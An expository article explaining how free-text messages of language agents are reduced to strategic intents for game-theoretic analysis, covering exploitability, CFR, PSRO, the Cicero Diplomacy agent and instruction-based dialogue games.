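# Reducing free-text messages to strategic intents for the game-theoretic analysis of language agents

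## Why game theory needs a short list of moves, and what exploitability measures

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide too. Its standard methods require every player to pick from a list of moves short enough for a computer to work through. A language agent, a program that uses a large language model to act by writing text, has no such list because it can send any text. To analyse these agents as players, researchers therefore often replace each message with an intent, a strategic label such as "propose $150" or "use an assertive tone". The finite list of labels is the intent set. The full game is the one in which players may send any text, and the abstract game is the smaller one in which they choose intents. Researchers can then use the tools of game theory, including exploitability, which measures how much a strategy could lose to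 the opponent best suited to beating it.

### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

For *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) hired people online to haggle over items from real Craigslist advertisements. In one scenario, both sides saw the asking price of $275 for a ten-year-old television, but the researchers told only the buyer about the buyer's target of $192.

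Situations like this are games with hidden information. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, represents such a game as a tree. Each branch is an action by a player or by chance, such as the deal of a card, and each end of the tree has a payoff for every player. At every point in between, the definition specifies whose turn it is and which actions are available. Information sets represent what is hidden by grouping positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. In He and colleagues' bargaining task, a buyer's target is 50%, 70% or 90% of the asking price. A seller who has just received an offer of $150 could be facing a buyer with any of these targets, and must reply without knowing which.

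A strategy assigns a probability to each available action at every information set. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against the other players' given strategies. When every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

### Exploitability in two-player zero-sum games

Equilibrium is most useful in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. There, as Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in their paper on the poker program Pluribus, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average whatever the opponent does, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players swap seats. More generally, such a game has a value, the average payoff that a player can secure against any opposition. The exploitability of a strategy is how far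 it falls short of that value when it meets a best response. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues write this shortfall, in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), as

δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π)),

where v* is the value of the game, π the strategy and b(π) the best response to it.

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0 and the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move a third of the time. Suppose a player instead chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays rock ties half the rounds, wins a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0. Always playing scissors loses to rock half the time and beats paper a quarter of the time, for an average of −0.25. Always playing paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.25. Paper is therefore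 the best response, and the exploitability of the rock-heavy strategy is 0.25. The exploitability of always playing rock is 1.

Always answering with paper is also risky, because an opponent who switches to scissors wins every round. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on learning to exploit particular opponents, describes this as a trade-off between safety and exploitation.

Match results are a poor substitute for exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained a simple reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from its score, to play Leduc poker, a toy game with a six-card deck. The agent lost 0.72 a game against a near-equilibrium opponent. A best response would have won 2.39 a game against it, averaged over the two seats. Equilibrium play does little to punish mistakes, so most of the agent's weakness didn't show in the match result. Exploitability also has a limitation,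 because it measures only the worst case. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play scores the same as a program that always resigns.

Exploitability also depends on which replies the best responder may choose from. If paper is removed from rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 0. Language agents therefore have two measures of exploitability. In abstract exploitability, the opponent may deviate only by choosing other intents from the intent set, while in full exploitability, the opponent may send any text. Low abstract exploitability does not by itself imply low full exploitability.

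### Several players and shared interests

Bargaining is only partly zero-sum, because the buyer and seller compete over the price but share an interest in reaching a deal. He et al. score a sale so that the buyer gets 1 at the target price, the seller gets 1 at the asking price, and both get 0 at the midpoint. For the television, the midpoint is $233.50, and a sale at $225 gives the buyer about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2. But an agent that ends the conversation without a deal gets −1, whether it is the buyer or the seller.

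In games like this, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) illustrates the problem with the Battle of the Sexes, a textbook game in which two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a football match. Going to either event together is an equilibrium, but if each person plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, they spend the evening apart.

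The same problem arises with three players, even when the payoffs sum to zero. In the Lemonade Stand Game, three players each choose a spot on a ring and want to be far from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but Brown and Sandholm point out that there are infinitely many ways to space three stands evenly, so players who each work out an equilibrium separately will probably not end up in one. Two players can also cooperate against the third. In the twelve-location version used in *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012), two cooperating players can earn 9 each and leave 6 for a third who picks spots at random. A measure that lets only one player deviate at a time does not capture this kind of loss.

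Analysts still want a number for such games, and the usual one is NashConv. Take a strategy profile σ, which is one strategy for each player. NashConv is the sum, over the players, of what each could gain by switching alone to a best response:

NashConv(σ) = Σᵢ [ max over σᵢ′ of uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ]

Here uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and σ₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's strategies. The sum is zero exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium. If both players in rock-paper-scissors use the rock-heavy strategy, each could gain 0.25, so NashConv is 0.5.

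Published exploitability figures need care because papers define the term differently. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use it for the two-player sum, whereas Timbers and colleagues and, more recently, *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) divide the sum by the number of players and would report 0.25 here. Outside two-player zero-sum games, a NashConv near zero means only that no player can gain much by deviating alone from that particular profile. It doesn't guarantee that a player's strategy will do well if the other players follow a different profile.

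### Two algorithms, CFR and PSRO

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced for poker, repeatedly plays a game against itself. At every information set, it tracks the regret for each action, which is the total over all rounds of how much more the player would have earned by taking that action there than by following the strategy it used. Each round is weighted by how likely chance and the other players were to lead to that point. On the next round, the algorithm picks actions in proportion to their positive regret, or uniformly at random if none is positive. Suppose a CFR player begins rock-paper-scissors by choosing evenly against the rock-heavy opponent from above. It earns 0 on average, where paper would have earned 0.25, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. Only paper has positive regret, so the CFR player chooses paper every time on the next round. When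 both sides learn this way, their strategies can keep changing in response to each other, but in two-player zero-sum games their average strategies over all rounds approach an equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's average regret after T rounds is at most Δ·|I|·√|A| / √T, where Δ is the range of payoffs, |I| the player's number of information sets and |A| the largest number of actions at any of them. Keeping that bound constant requires the number of rounds to grow in proportion to |A| and to the square of |I|.

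Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from Lanctot and colleagues, starts with a few strategies and repeatedly adds more. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) divides this loop into three phases. First, the algorithm simulates matches to fill in a table of how the strategies collected so far do against one another. Second, it solves that small game, for instance by finding an equilibrium mix. Third, it uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response to the mix, adds it to the collection and begins again. If the collection holds only rock, the first response is paper and the next is scissors. With all three in the table, the solution is to play each a third of the time, and no further response gains anything. Lanctot and colleagues use the same game to show that the double oracle algorithm, the exact procedure that PSRO generalises, must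 in the worst case add every strategy before it stops. The theory behind PSRO also centres on two-player zero-sum games, and its guarantees do not carry over to other games.

### How many messages there are

A language model writes a message as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V to the power L strings of length L. The people in He and colleagues' bargaining data used 13,928 distinct tokens and wrote an average of 15.5 tokens per turn, which gives 13,928 to the power 15.5, or about 10⁶⁴, possible strings. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten continuations made sense at each step, there would still be about 3 × 10¹⁵ possible messages for a single turn.

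*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets in two-player limit Texas hold'em, about a tenth of the number of sensible messages in that one turn of talk. A standard version of CFR stores two numbers for every action at every information set. Johanson calculated that it would need 523 terabytes of memory to solve the game, even after merging strategically identical hands. The largest no-limit game he measured, where players may bet almost any whole number of dollars, has 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ states. By comparison, there are more than 10¹⁹² possible conversations of three average-length messages, using the crude count that includes gibberish.

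So CFR cannot build its table for raw text. PSRO needs no such table, because a neural network can represent a strategy without listing its moves, and one could in principle train a network to write whole messages. The difficulty is then the search, because a new strategy is a true best response only if training has found the best of all possible messages, and training tries only a tiny fraction of them. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) apply both algorithms to dialogue in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, and concede that PSRO "can never truly explore the infinite landscape of language". An imperfect search can miss a lot even in poker. Timbers and colleagues trained a network to exploit a player who always calls, in a no-limit game cut down to four actions, and it won 1.61 of the 2.33 big blinds available per game.

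Poker researchers used abstraction to shrink games that were too large. Pluribus considered between one and 14 bet sizes at a time, since a bet of $201 is little different from a bet of $200. When an opponent's first-round bet differed slightly from the sizes on its list, Pluribus rounded it to a nearby one. Other abstractions group similar positions. In *Abstraction Agent* (2026), language models use a written description of the game to propose and score the features for grouping positions. It is fairly clear what rounding a bet means because bets are numbers, but messages have no such scale, so somebody has to decide which differences between them matter.

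### Intent set, intent labeller, message generator

Systems that apply game theory to language agents connect messages to intents through three components. These are a set of intents, a labeller that maps each message to an intent, and a generator that turns the intent selected by the strategy back into text. The labeller can be a trained model or a handful of rules. CFR, PSRO or any other method then works on the intents. The kind of intent varies between systems. In Cicero, Meta's agent for the board game Diplomacy, intents are planned moves on the board, while in the work of Gemp and colleagues they are instructions to a language model, such as a tone to adopt. For the prisoner's dilemma, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses about the simplest labeller possible. The model produces a single token, and "C" counts as cooperation, "D" as defection,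 and anything else as an illegal move, which is penalised.

The idea that an utterance is a kind of move is much older. The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people often do something by speaking, such as promising, warning or naming a ship. John Searle, in *Speech Acts* (1969), separated the force of an utterance (a promise, a request) from its content (what the speaker promises or requests). Designers of early dialogue systems kept their lists of acts short for a practical reason, because they had very little data. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011) describes NJFun, a telephone system from around 2000 that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. It learned only whether to ask the caller an open or a restrictive question and whether to confirm what it had heard. Those two kinds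 of choice still allowed 2⁴², or about four trillion, possible policies.

The system built by He and colleagues has all three components, and the television example shows how they fit together. The buyer writes that $275 is a little high for a set that old, asks the seller to come down and suggests $150. The labeller, an ordered list of pattern-matching rules, reduces this to propose(150), which has a force and a content in Searle's sense. The system uses fewer than ten intents, including greet, inquire, propose, counter and agree. For an agent playing the seller, it rescales prices so that the asking price is 1 and a floor at 70% of it is 0, which puts $150 at about −0.52. A neural network trained on past dialogues takes the sequence of acts as input and selects the next one, such as a counter-offer at 0.64, or $245. The generator then retrieves replies that people gave at similar points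 in other conversations, ranks those with a similar context higher, and fills in the new price.

In the recorded dialogue, the human seller countered at $245 and offered free delivery if the buyer lived near enough. The label for that message is just counter(245). The buyer then offered $225 including delivery, labelled counter(225), and the seller agreed. He et al. made the labels this coarse on purpose. The labeller and the generator have access to the whole conversation, but the component that chooses the strategy receives only the labels, so it treats this as an ordinary sale at $225. The payoff depends only on the price, so it also doesn't reflect that the seller has to deliver the television.

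## Cicero: intents as planned moves in Diplomacy

In the television sale, the label recorded only a price, so it left out the free delivery. Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, looks like a better fit for intents, because most of what its players need to agree on is how to move their pieces, and a list of moves can record that exactly. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported that Cicero, whose intents are such lists, scored more than twice the human average in an online league.

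### The rules of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power, such as England or Turkey, and compete for a map of 75 regions. Thirty-four of the regions are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright. Each player starts with three or four units (armies or fleets) and can build more by capturing supply centres. On a movement turn, every player writes an order for each unit. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. All players reveal their orders at once.

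A region can hold only one unit, and all units are equally strong, so support decides most fights. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy while Germany sends one there from Munich, and neither gets in. If a second French army, in Marseilles, supports the move, France has two units to Germany's one and takes Burgundy. But an Italian attack on Marseilles cuts that support and restores the tie. Players may also support each other's units, and it is hard to make progress without such help.

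Players negotiate privately in pairs before writing their orders each spring and autumn. They can propose moves, promise an alliance, pass on rumours or question a third player's honesty, and no agreement is binding. In the league that Cicero joined, each round of talks lasted five minutes and games stopped at the end of the game year 1908. If nobody had won by then, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of supply centres. An equal share among the seven players is 14.3%. A popular variant, no-press Diplomacy, has the same board and orders but no messages.

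Even no-press Diplomacy, in which players exchange no messages, has an enormous number of possible moves. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an average of 26 valid orders per unit, and Anthony and colleagues estimate that a turn has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders. Replacing messages with moves therefore produces a finite but large set of intents.

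### Labelling messages with moves

Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the most likely set of actions that its sender and recipient will take if no further dialogue follows. An action consists of one order for each of a player's units, and the intent covers the current turn and several future ones. So a question, a promise and a threat can all have the same intent if they would lead to the same moves.

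To train a message generator on intents, the researchers needed to label almost 13 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.net. They trained an intent labeller, a language model that predicts both players' moves from the conversation and the state of the board. They did not use the moves that the players went on to make as labels, because a sender might have lied or a later message might have changed the plan.

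To keep lies out of the labeller's training data, Cicero's developers scored every turn by how likely it was that a player would start the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5% with the highest scores. To deal with changes of plan, they cut off each conversation right after the message they wanted to label. They then added two invented messages in which the sender and the recipient each confirm that they have entered their orders, so that the labeller would predict moves as if the two players had just reached an agreement.

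In one illustration, England asks France whether the English fleet in the North Sea should support the French army in Belgium. The label for that message is that England supports Belgium and France holds there. France replies that the army is moving to Holland, and England answers that it will support France in. England's answer doesn't name a region, but the labeller infers from the conversation that France will move from Belgium to Holland with England's support.

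The researchers tested the labeller on 194 messages that they had labelled by hand with the orders mentioned in the text. A baseline without the special steps predicted moves that included those orders for 77% of the messages. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreement raised it to 93%, and removing likely lies raised it to 97%. The test checks only orders, so the 97% means that the labeller is good at detecting moves. It doesn't measure how much of an ordinary message is about moves.

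### From a chosen intent to a message

Cicero's message generator is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it to reproduce the messages in the human games, given the conversation so far, the board, recent moves and the intent label. It learned to write text that fits a label, so Cicero's planner can steer it during a game by supplying its own label.

Cicero fills in its own half of the intent with its currently planned action, which makes it largely honest about its plans. Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert on the Cicero team, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that there was a good strategic reason for this. For the recipient's half, Cicero considers only actions that the recipient is reasonably likely to play and that people would plausibly discuss at that point. The cut-off for both is a tenth of the probability of the most likely action. Cicero then picks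 the remaining action that is best for itself. A model that imitates people fills in the future turns. Cicero recomputes the intent whenever it sends or receives a message and plays its latest plan at the deadline, so a message that was honest when sent may no longer match Cicero's plan a few minutes later.

Two expert players rated messages from three generators in 126 game situations to test whether intents improved the messages. Both experts were co-authors and had picked situations they found interesting, but they did not know which generator had written each message.

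| What the generator receives | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Adding the intent cut the number of messages inconsistent with the plan from 21 to 9. Most of the gain in consistency with the board came from showing the generator the board. Generators without intents already wrote messages that were fairly consistent with the plan, perhaps because many messages fit more than one plan.

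### How text affects the plan

To choose its moves, Cicero has to predict everyone else's. Relying on a model that only imitates people is risky, because a player can manipulate it with a single false message. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, the imitation model gives a probability of about 94% that England will convoy an army to Norway. Russia would much prefer that the army go to Belgium and writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model now gives Belgium a probability of 85%. According to the researchers, people usually send such thanks after a real agreement, and the model wrongly treats the thanks as a cause of the move.

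Cicero combines imitation with planning through piKL, an algorithm that Jacob, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). It assumes that each player i wants a high score but also tends to act as people usually do in that situation. Formally, the player chooses a policy, or strategy, πᵢ to maximise

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

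where uᵢ is the expected score and π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. The anchor policy τᵢ is the imitation model's prediction, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far πᵢ departs from it. The number λ sets the price of departing. In each round, the algorithm computes the value Qᵢ(a) of every action a against the other players' average policies so far, and sets

πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) · exp(Qᵢ(a) / λ).

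It then averages the results over all rounds.

Suppose that Cicero, playing France, has offered England a truce. England can retreat, which is worth 0.5 to England, or attack, which is worth 0.6. These values are fixed, and λ is 0.1. England has sent a friendly reply, and the anchor policy gives retreat a probability of 0.8. The weight on retreat is 0.8 × e⁵, or about 118.7, and the weight on attack is 0.2 × e⁶, or about 80.7, so the predicted probability of a retreat is 118.7 / 199.4, or about 0.60. If England had sent a vaguer reply that left the anchor at 0.5, with the same board and payoffs, the predicted probability would be about 0.27, so the difference comes entirely from England's message.

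The wording of messages affects these predictions only through the anchor policy. The imitation model behind that policy takes the conversation itself as input, so incoming messages do not have to pass through the intent labeller first. A message can affect the plan only by changing the probabilities of moves. Cicero considers 35 candidate actions per player, which it selects partly with the anchor policy, so these changes can also help put a move on the list. The values come from a separate network that takes the board and recent moves as input, but no text.

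The parameter λ determines how much the text counts. When predicting other players' moves, Cicero draws λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, with some rescaling, to allow for both players who do what the conversation suggests and players who follow their own interests. In the example, the friendly reply would give a 0.74 chance of a retreat with λ at 0.3, but an attack would be practically certain with λ at 0.001. Cicero relies on this calculation to discount promises that a player would gain by breaking, and never classifies a message as a lie.

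When it chooses its own action, Cicero maximises uᵢ(a) + λ log τᵢ(a) with λ at only 0.003. Bakhtin and colleagues say that planning eliminates the weakness to false thanks, and the formula shows roughly how. If the 15% probability not assigned to Belgium were all on Norway, the anchor would favour Belgium by 0.003 × ln(0.85 / 0.15), or about 0.005. Cicero would therefore still go to Norway if that move's expected value were more than about 0.005 higher, on a scale where a win is worth 1. The text has much more influence on Cicero's predictions about other players, where λ can be a hundred times larger, and those predictions affect which move looks best.

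Conversations are private, so Cicero runs piKL separately with each of the other players and does not assume that France knows what Italy and Austria have discussed. Bakhtin and colleagues note that piKL provably converges to an equilibrium, but the equilibrium is of a game that includes the penalty for unusual play, so an opponent who cares only about the score could still have a profitable deviation.

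### Training without conversations

Cicero's value network learned from self-play games without dialogue, since simulating the conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation. The researchers tried to preserve the effects of dialogue by training with an anchor policy that imitates the joint moves of all seven players. For example, if Germany has privately agreed to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich, France will tend to move to whichever region Germany supports. A model that predicts the two players' orders separately would often mismatch them, but one that predicts them together can learn the pattern from the board alone.

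From this, the network learns roughly how much players can coordinate in general. It gets information about who is on good terms with whom only from their moves, so it gives a position the same value whether two neighbours have spent the past three years exchanging friendly or hostile messages.

### Filters that read the text

Before sending a message, Cicero runs it through several filters, one of which checks whether the text fits the intent. This filter uses the imitation model to estimate the probability of Cicero's planned action with and without the new message in the conversation, and rejects the message if adding it lowers the probability by more than 0.005. Experts annotated 1,013 messages and found that 20 contradicted their intents. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but also rejected 24% of the others. The threshold was chosen using the same set, so the filter could perform somewhat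 worse on new messages.

A second filter estimates how a message would affect Cicero's score. Cicero samples eight messages for one intent. For each, it adds the message to the conversation, recomputes the anchor policy, reruns piKL and calculates the expected score of its planned action against the recipient's new predicted policy. If the best and worst messages differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of 1.1, Cicero discards the worst three and picks at random from the rest. The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. In a test on 127 situations, experts who had a preference chose the accepted message over the rejected one 62% of the time.

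The value filter scores the text of each message because two messages with the same intent can have different consequences. If Cicero is planning an attack, for example, one message might reveal the target while another omits it. Under Cicero's own design, then, the intent is an incomplete summary of a message. The filter accounts for some of what the intent leaves out, but it compares only eight messages at a time and scores each by its effect on the recipient's next moves.

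Sixteen classifiers also look for nonsense, such as wrong place names and contradictions. Together they rejected 53% of the messages generated during the league games.

### Results against people and in simulation

Cicero played 40 league games between 19 August and 13 October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but players did not know that Cicero was in their game. Judging by the in-game messages, nobody noticed, although one player voiced a suspicion in a chat afterwards.

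Conversation changed how Cicero played. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how many times per game a player supported another player's move and that move took place. The average was 2.1 with the orders Cicero would have given before any conversation and 2.6 with its final orders. Human players averaged 3.5.

The league tested the whole system at once, so its results don't isolate the contribution of the intents. Simulated games come closer to doing so, though their results are hard to interpret. Against six agents that imitate people, Cicero scored 32.0%, while a version without intents scored 35.5%, even with all its filters also switched off. Against six copies of Cicero, the version without intents scored 14.5%, almost exactly an equal share among seven players.

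Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the first result to the number of messages. A more talkative Cicero, which sent about four times as many, scored 50.4% against the imitation agents. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well, so the imitation agents responded to frequent messages with friendly moves, almost regardless of content. Against six ordinary copies of Cicero, the talkative version scored only 15.7%. Sending more messages raised Cicero's score against the imitation agents by 18 percentage points, but an analysis of intents alone would have missed this effect because the number of messages isn't part of any intent.

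### What the intents leave out

During development, Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents that could have specified a tone, covered the moves of third parties or focused a message on particular moves. They decided against them because richer intents are harder to label in human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to give the language model inputs unlike those in its training data. Tone is especially hard to choose because the planner compares options by their expected score, and a value network that takes no text as input can't directly distinguish a warm message from a cold one.

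Tone still mattered, so the researchers controlled it by hand. Diplomacy experts wrote friendly opening messages, and Cicero's generator received two of them as examples before writing its first message of a game. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, raters preferred the messages produced this way 73% of the time. Lists of banned words and phrases kept out insults and other rude language.

The researchers also name limits on Cicero's strategic use of dialogue. Its intents give it little control over when to ask a question, explain a move or reveal information for strategic effect. The generator asks questions because it imitates people, but the planner cannot choose when. Cicero also reasons about dialogue only in terms of moves on the current turn. The imitation model reads the earlier conversation, so an old quarrel can affect its predictions, but Cicero doesn't consider how today's message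 might affect a relationship several turns later. A later study of games between Cicero and people examines what its messages lack.

### Exploitability without messages

Bakhtin and colleagues report no exploitability score for Cicero, either over intents or over free text. The published exploitability measurements come from no-press Diplomacy, where an exploiter can make moves but can't send messages. Researchers usually play one exploiter against six copies of an agent, and any score above 14.3% means the exploiter has found a weakness.

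Anthony and colleagues built their exploiter from a sampled best response, which draws a limited number of candidate actions, tries each against a few sampled sets of moves by the other players, and plays the one with the highest estimated value. Against the agents they had trained by reinforcement learning, the strongest exploiters won 48% of the time. Because the search is so limited, this is a lower bound on how exploitable the agents are. For one of their agents, the exploiter's margin over an equal share was 0.16 when it sampled one set of opposing moves and 0.34 when it sampled four.

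Anthony and colleagues also measured a "few-shot" version, in which the exploiter gets little information about its target. This score fell during training, but the strongest exploit they found hardly changed. A low few-shot score also does not prove skill, because six poor players could get one by following fixed moves and uniting against anyone who deviates.

Gray and colleagues tested their agent, SearchBot, in three ways. On each turn, SearchBot considers a limited set of likely actions and approximates an equilibrium among them, assuming that everyone will play like an imitation model afterwards. The first test looked only at this small game, where exploitability fell as the algorithm ran and the result approached an equilibrium. In the second, they trained an exploiter that could play any legal orders for the whole game. SearchBot was too slow to train against, so the exploiter trained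 against a faster neural network that imitated it, and scored at least 42%. In the third, two leading human players took turns against six copies of SearchBot and averaged only 5.7% over 35 games.

The imitation was weaker than SearchBot, and Gray and colleagues think the original is almost certainly harder to exploit. Still, the three results show that measured exploitability depends heavily on which deviations an exploiter may try and how thoroughly it searches. Measuring exploitability in the small game is much like measuring abstract exploitability, since the small game restricts both the actions and what can happen next. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trains exploiters directly against the search agent, so it needs no imitation, but it does this in a two-player version of the game.

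None of these exploiters could write messages. The closest evidence on text is the message falsely thanking England and the success of talkative agents, and both concern opponents that imitate people. Nobody in this line of work trained an opponent to find the messages that would harm Cicero most.

### Diplomacy agents since Cicero

More recent language models can play Diplomacy without special training, and researchers have mostly let them write messages freely. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets any model play through prompts alone, and found that larger models do best but smaller ones still play adequately. In Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy*, each model may send up to five messages per negotiation phase, privately or to everyone, before it submits its orders in secret. *How Far Can Machine Translation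 Quality Take You?* (2026) uses a variant called Welfare Diplomacy, in which players earn points for having more supply centres than units. The players exchange five rounds of messages per phase but do not explicitly reveal the details of their orders, so a labeller like Cicero's would have less evidence of their intended moves.

In these systems, a message is text that another model reads, with no intent for a planner to choose and no abstract game for an algorithm to solve. When researchers label messages, they generally do so afterwards, to describe how the agents negotiated. For *SPIN-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet annotated 1,864 Diplomacy messages on six measures, such as whether a message fits the sender's stated objectives and whether it refers to other players' intentions. Every model scored above 0.98 on the first, so that measure hardly separates them. They differed more in style.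 DeepSeek-R1 scored highest for using conditional plans, at about 0.51, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest for referring to others' intentions, at about 0.47.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) sorts messages by tactic. The "game move" category covers plans, thoughts and goals about a move, while other categories cover matters such as building rapport. Nearly everything Cicero's intents can express would fall under "game move".

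A predefined list of tactics can also miss habits that agents develop during training. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for such habits with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into features that people can try to interpret. Its hypotheses include growing use of "us vs them" rhetoric and more explicit exchanges of favours. Another feature is diplomacy in a foreign language. In Cicero's scheme, two messages that propose the same moves in different languages could have the same intent.

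Some experiments fix part of the strategy before the model starts writing. In a case study from *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a model plays France against a bloc of hostile powers and has to improve their attitude towards it. The prompt specifies a method of persuasion, such as appealing to reason, and the model chooses the wording. The researchers chose the method, but a game-theoretic solver could pick one from a list instead.

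## Solving a dialogue game whose moves are instructions to a language model

In *States as Strings as Strategies*, Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2024) let a solver choose from such a list. Each move is an instruction to a language model, such as "use an assertive tone", and the model then writes the message. The solver can choose the tone because a tone can be an intent in these games. Cicero's developers had to set its tone by hand because its intents covered only moves on the board. Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues later revised the paper and retitled it *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*.

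### From a conversation to a game tree

Gemp and colleagues considered two other kinds of move, but a short list of instructions avoids the problems of both. If each whole message counted as a move, the solver would have to find the best string at every point in the conversation, and it would make no use of the language model's skill at writing. If players instead adjusted the model's internal weights, their strategies would be continuous, and an equilibrium might not exist. The weights are also hard to interpret.

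On each turn, a player chooses a recipient and an instruction. The software puts the instruction into a prompt along with the conversation so far and the player's private information, and the language model writes the message. The game tree treats this message as a chance event. A number called the seed determines how the model's random word choices turn out, so the same prompt and seed always produce the same message. The tree has one chance branch for each seed in a small fixed set. Play stops after a set number of messages, or when a language model judges that the conversation is over. A language model, given another prompt, then works out what each player has earned.

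An information set consists of the public conversation, the player's private information and the instructions the player has used so far. The opponent's instructions stay hidden, although a reader may be able to guess them from the text. Unlike Cicero, the solver needs no intent labeller, because each player knows its own instruction and the opponent's message enters the game as plain text. The intent set therefore limits only the players' actions.

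The trees still grow quickly. With four tones, two seeds and one possible recipient, each message multiplies the number of branches by eight. A game with four messages has 4,096 possible endings, and building its full tree requires generating 4,680 messages and making a scoring call for each ending.

### Meetings, fruit and debates

In the scheduling game, each player has a private list of days they can meet and a private value for each day. If the players agree on a day, each earns their own value for it. Otherwise, both earn nothing. The moves can be either days to propose or tones. If they are tones, the language model decides which day to suggest.

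In the fruit game, players earn the change in the value of their basket. In a sample prompt, Bob has an apple and two bananas, and values an apple at 10, a banana at 5, a kiwi at 3 and a blueberry at 1. Swapping a banana for two kiwis would earn him 1. His instruction is to use a calm tone.

In the debate game, one model argues for a statement on one of twenty topics and the other argues against it. The moves are Aristotle's three modes of persuasion: logos (appeal to reason), ethos (appeal to the speaker's character) and pathos (appeal to emotion). Each side gets a score between 0 and 1.

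These games consist of text, so a language model can also write new ones. Gemp and colleagues gave a model a few examples and had it generate names, baskets and valuations, which produced enough games for them to report averages.

### Does the message reflect the instruction?

The solver's choice of instruction matters only if the language model follows it. To test this, Gemp and colleagues showed debate messages to a model and asked which instruction had produced each one. When the prompt defined the three modes, the model was right for 75 of 100 messages, compared with about 33 expected from guessing. It recognised 98% of the logos messages, but only 61% of the pathos and 56% of the ethos messages. Without definitions, it was right for 59% of 80 messages, and its 32% accuracy for ethos was no better than guessing.

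The paper describes the judge as a held-out model, but the same language model wrote the messages, so the same notion of what ethos sounds like may have shaped both the messages and the judgments. The 75% is also the score for the small version of Google's PaLM 2. The large version, which the revised paper uses in its later experiments, scored 47% in debate, 43% in fruit trading and 26% in scheduling.

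A low score doesn't by itself invalidate the game. Gemp and colleagues point out that "stern", "frank" and "terse" might all lead to the same message, and that games with hidden information allow for this. An instruction could also change the course of a negotiation without being recognisable in any single message. But the low scores make it harder to interpret an equilibrium as advice about tone. If "assertive" and "calm" produce much the same text, a preference for one over the other may have little to do with assertiveness.

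### Errors in the scoring

The payoffs come from a language model's reading of the conversation, which can be wrong. Gemp and colleagues noticed that the scoring model sometimes counted a trade as agreed when the last message was only a counter-proposal. For example, if the conversation ends with Bob asking for three kiwis in return for a banana, he should earn 0, but a scorer that treats his request as a deal would give him 4.

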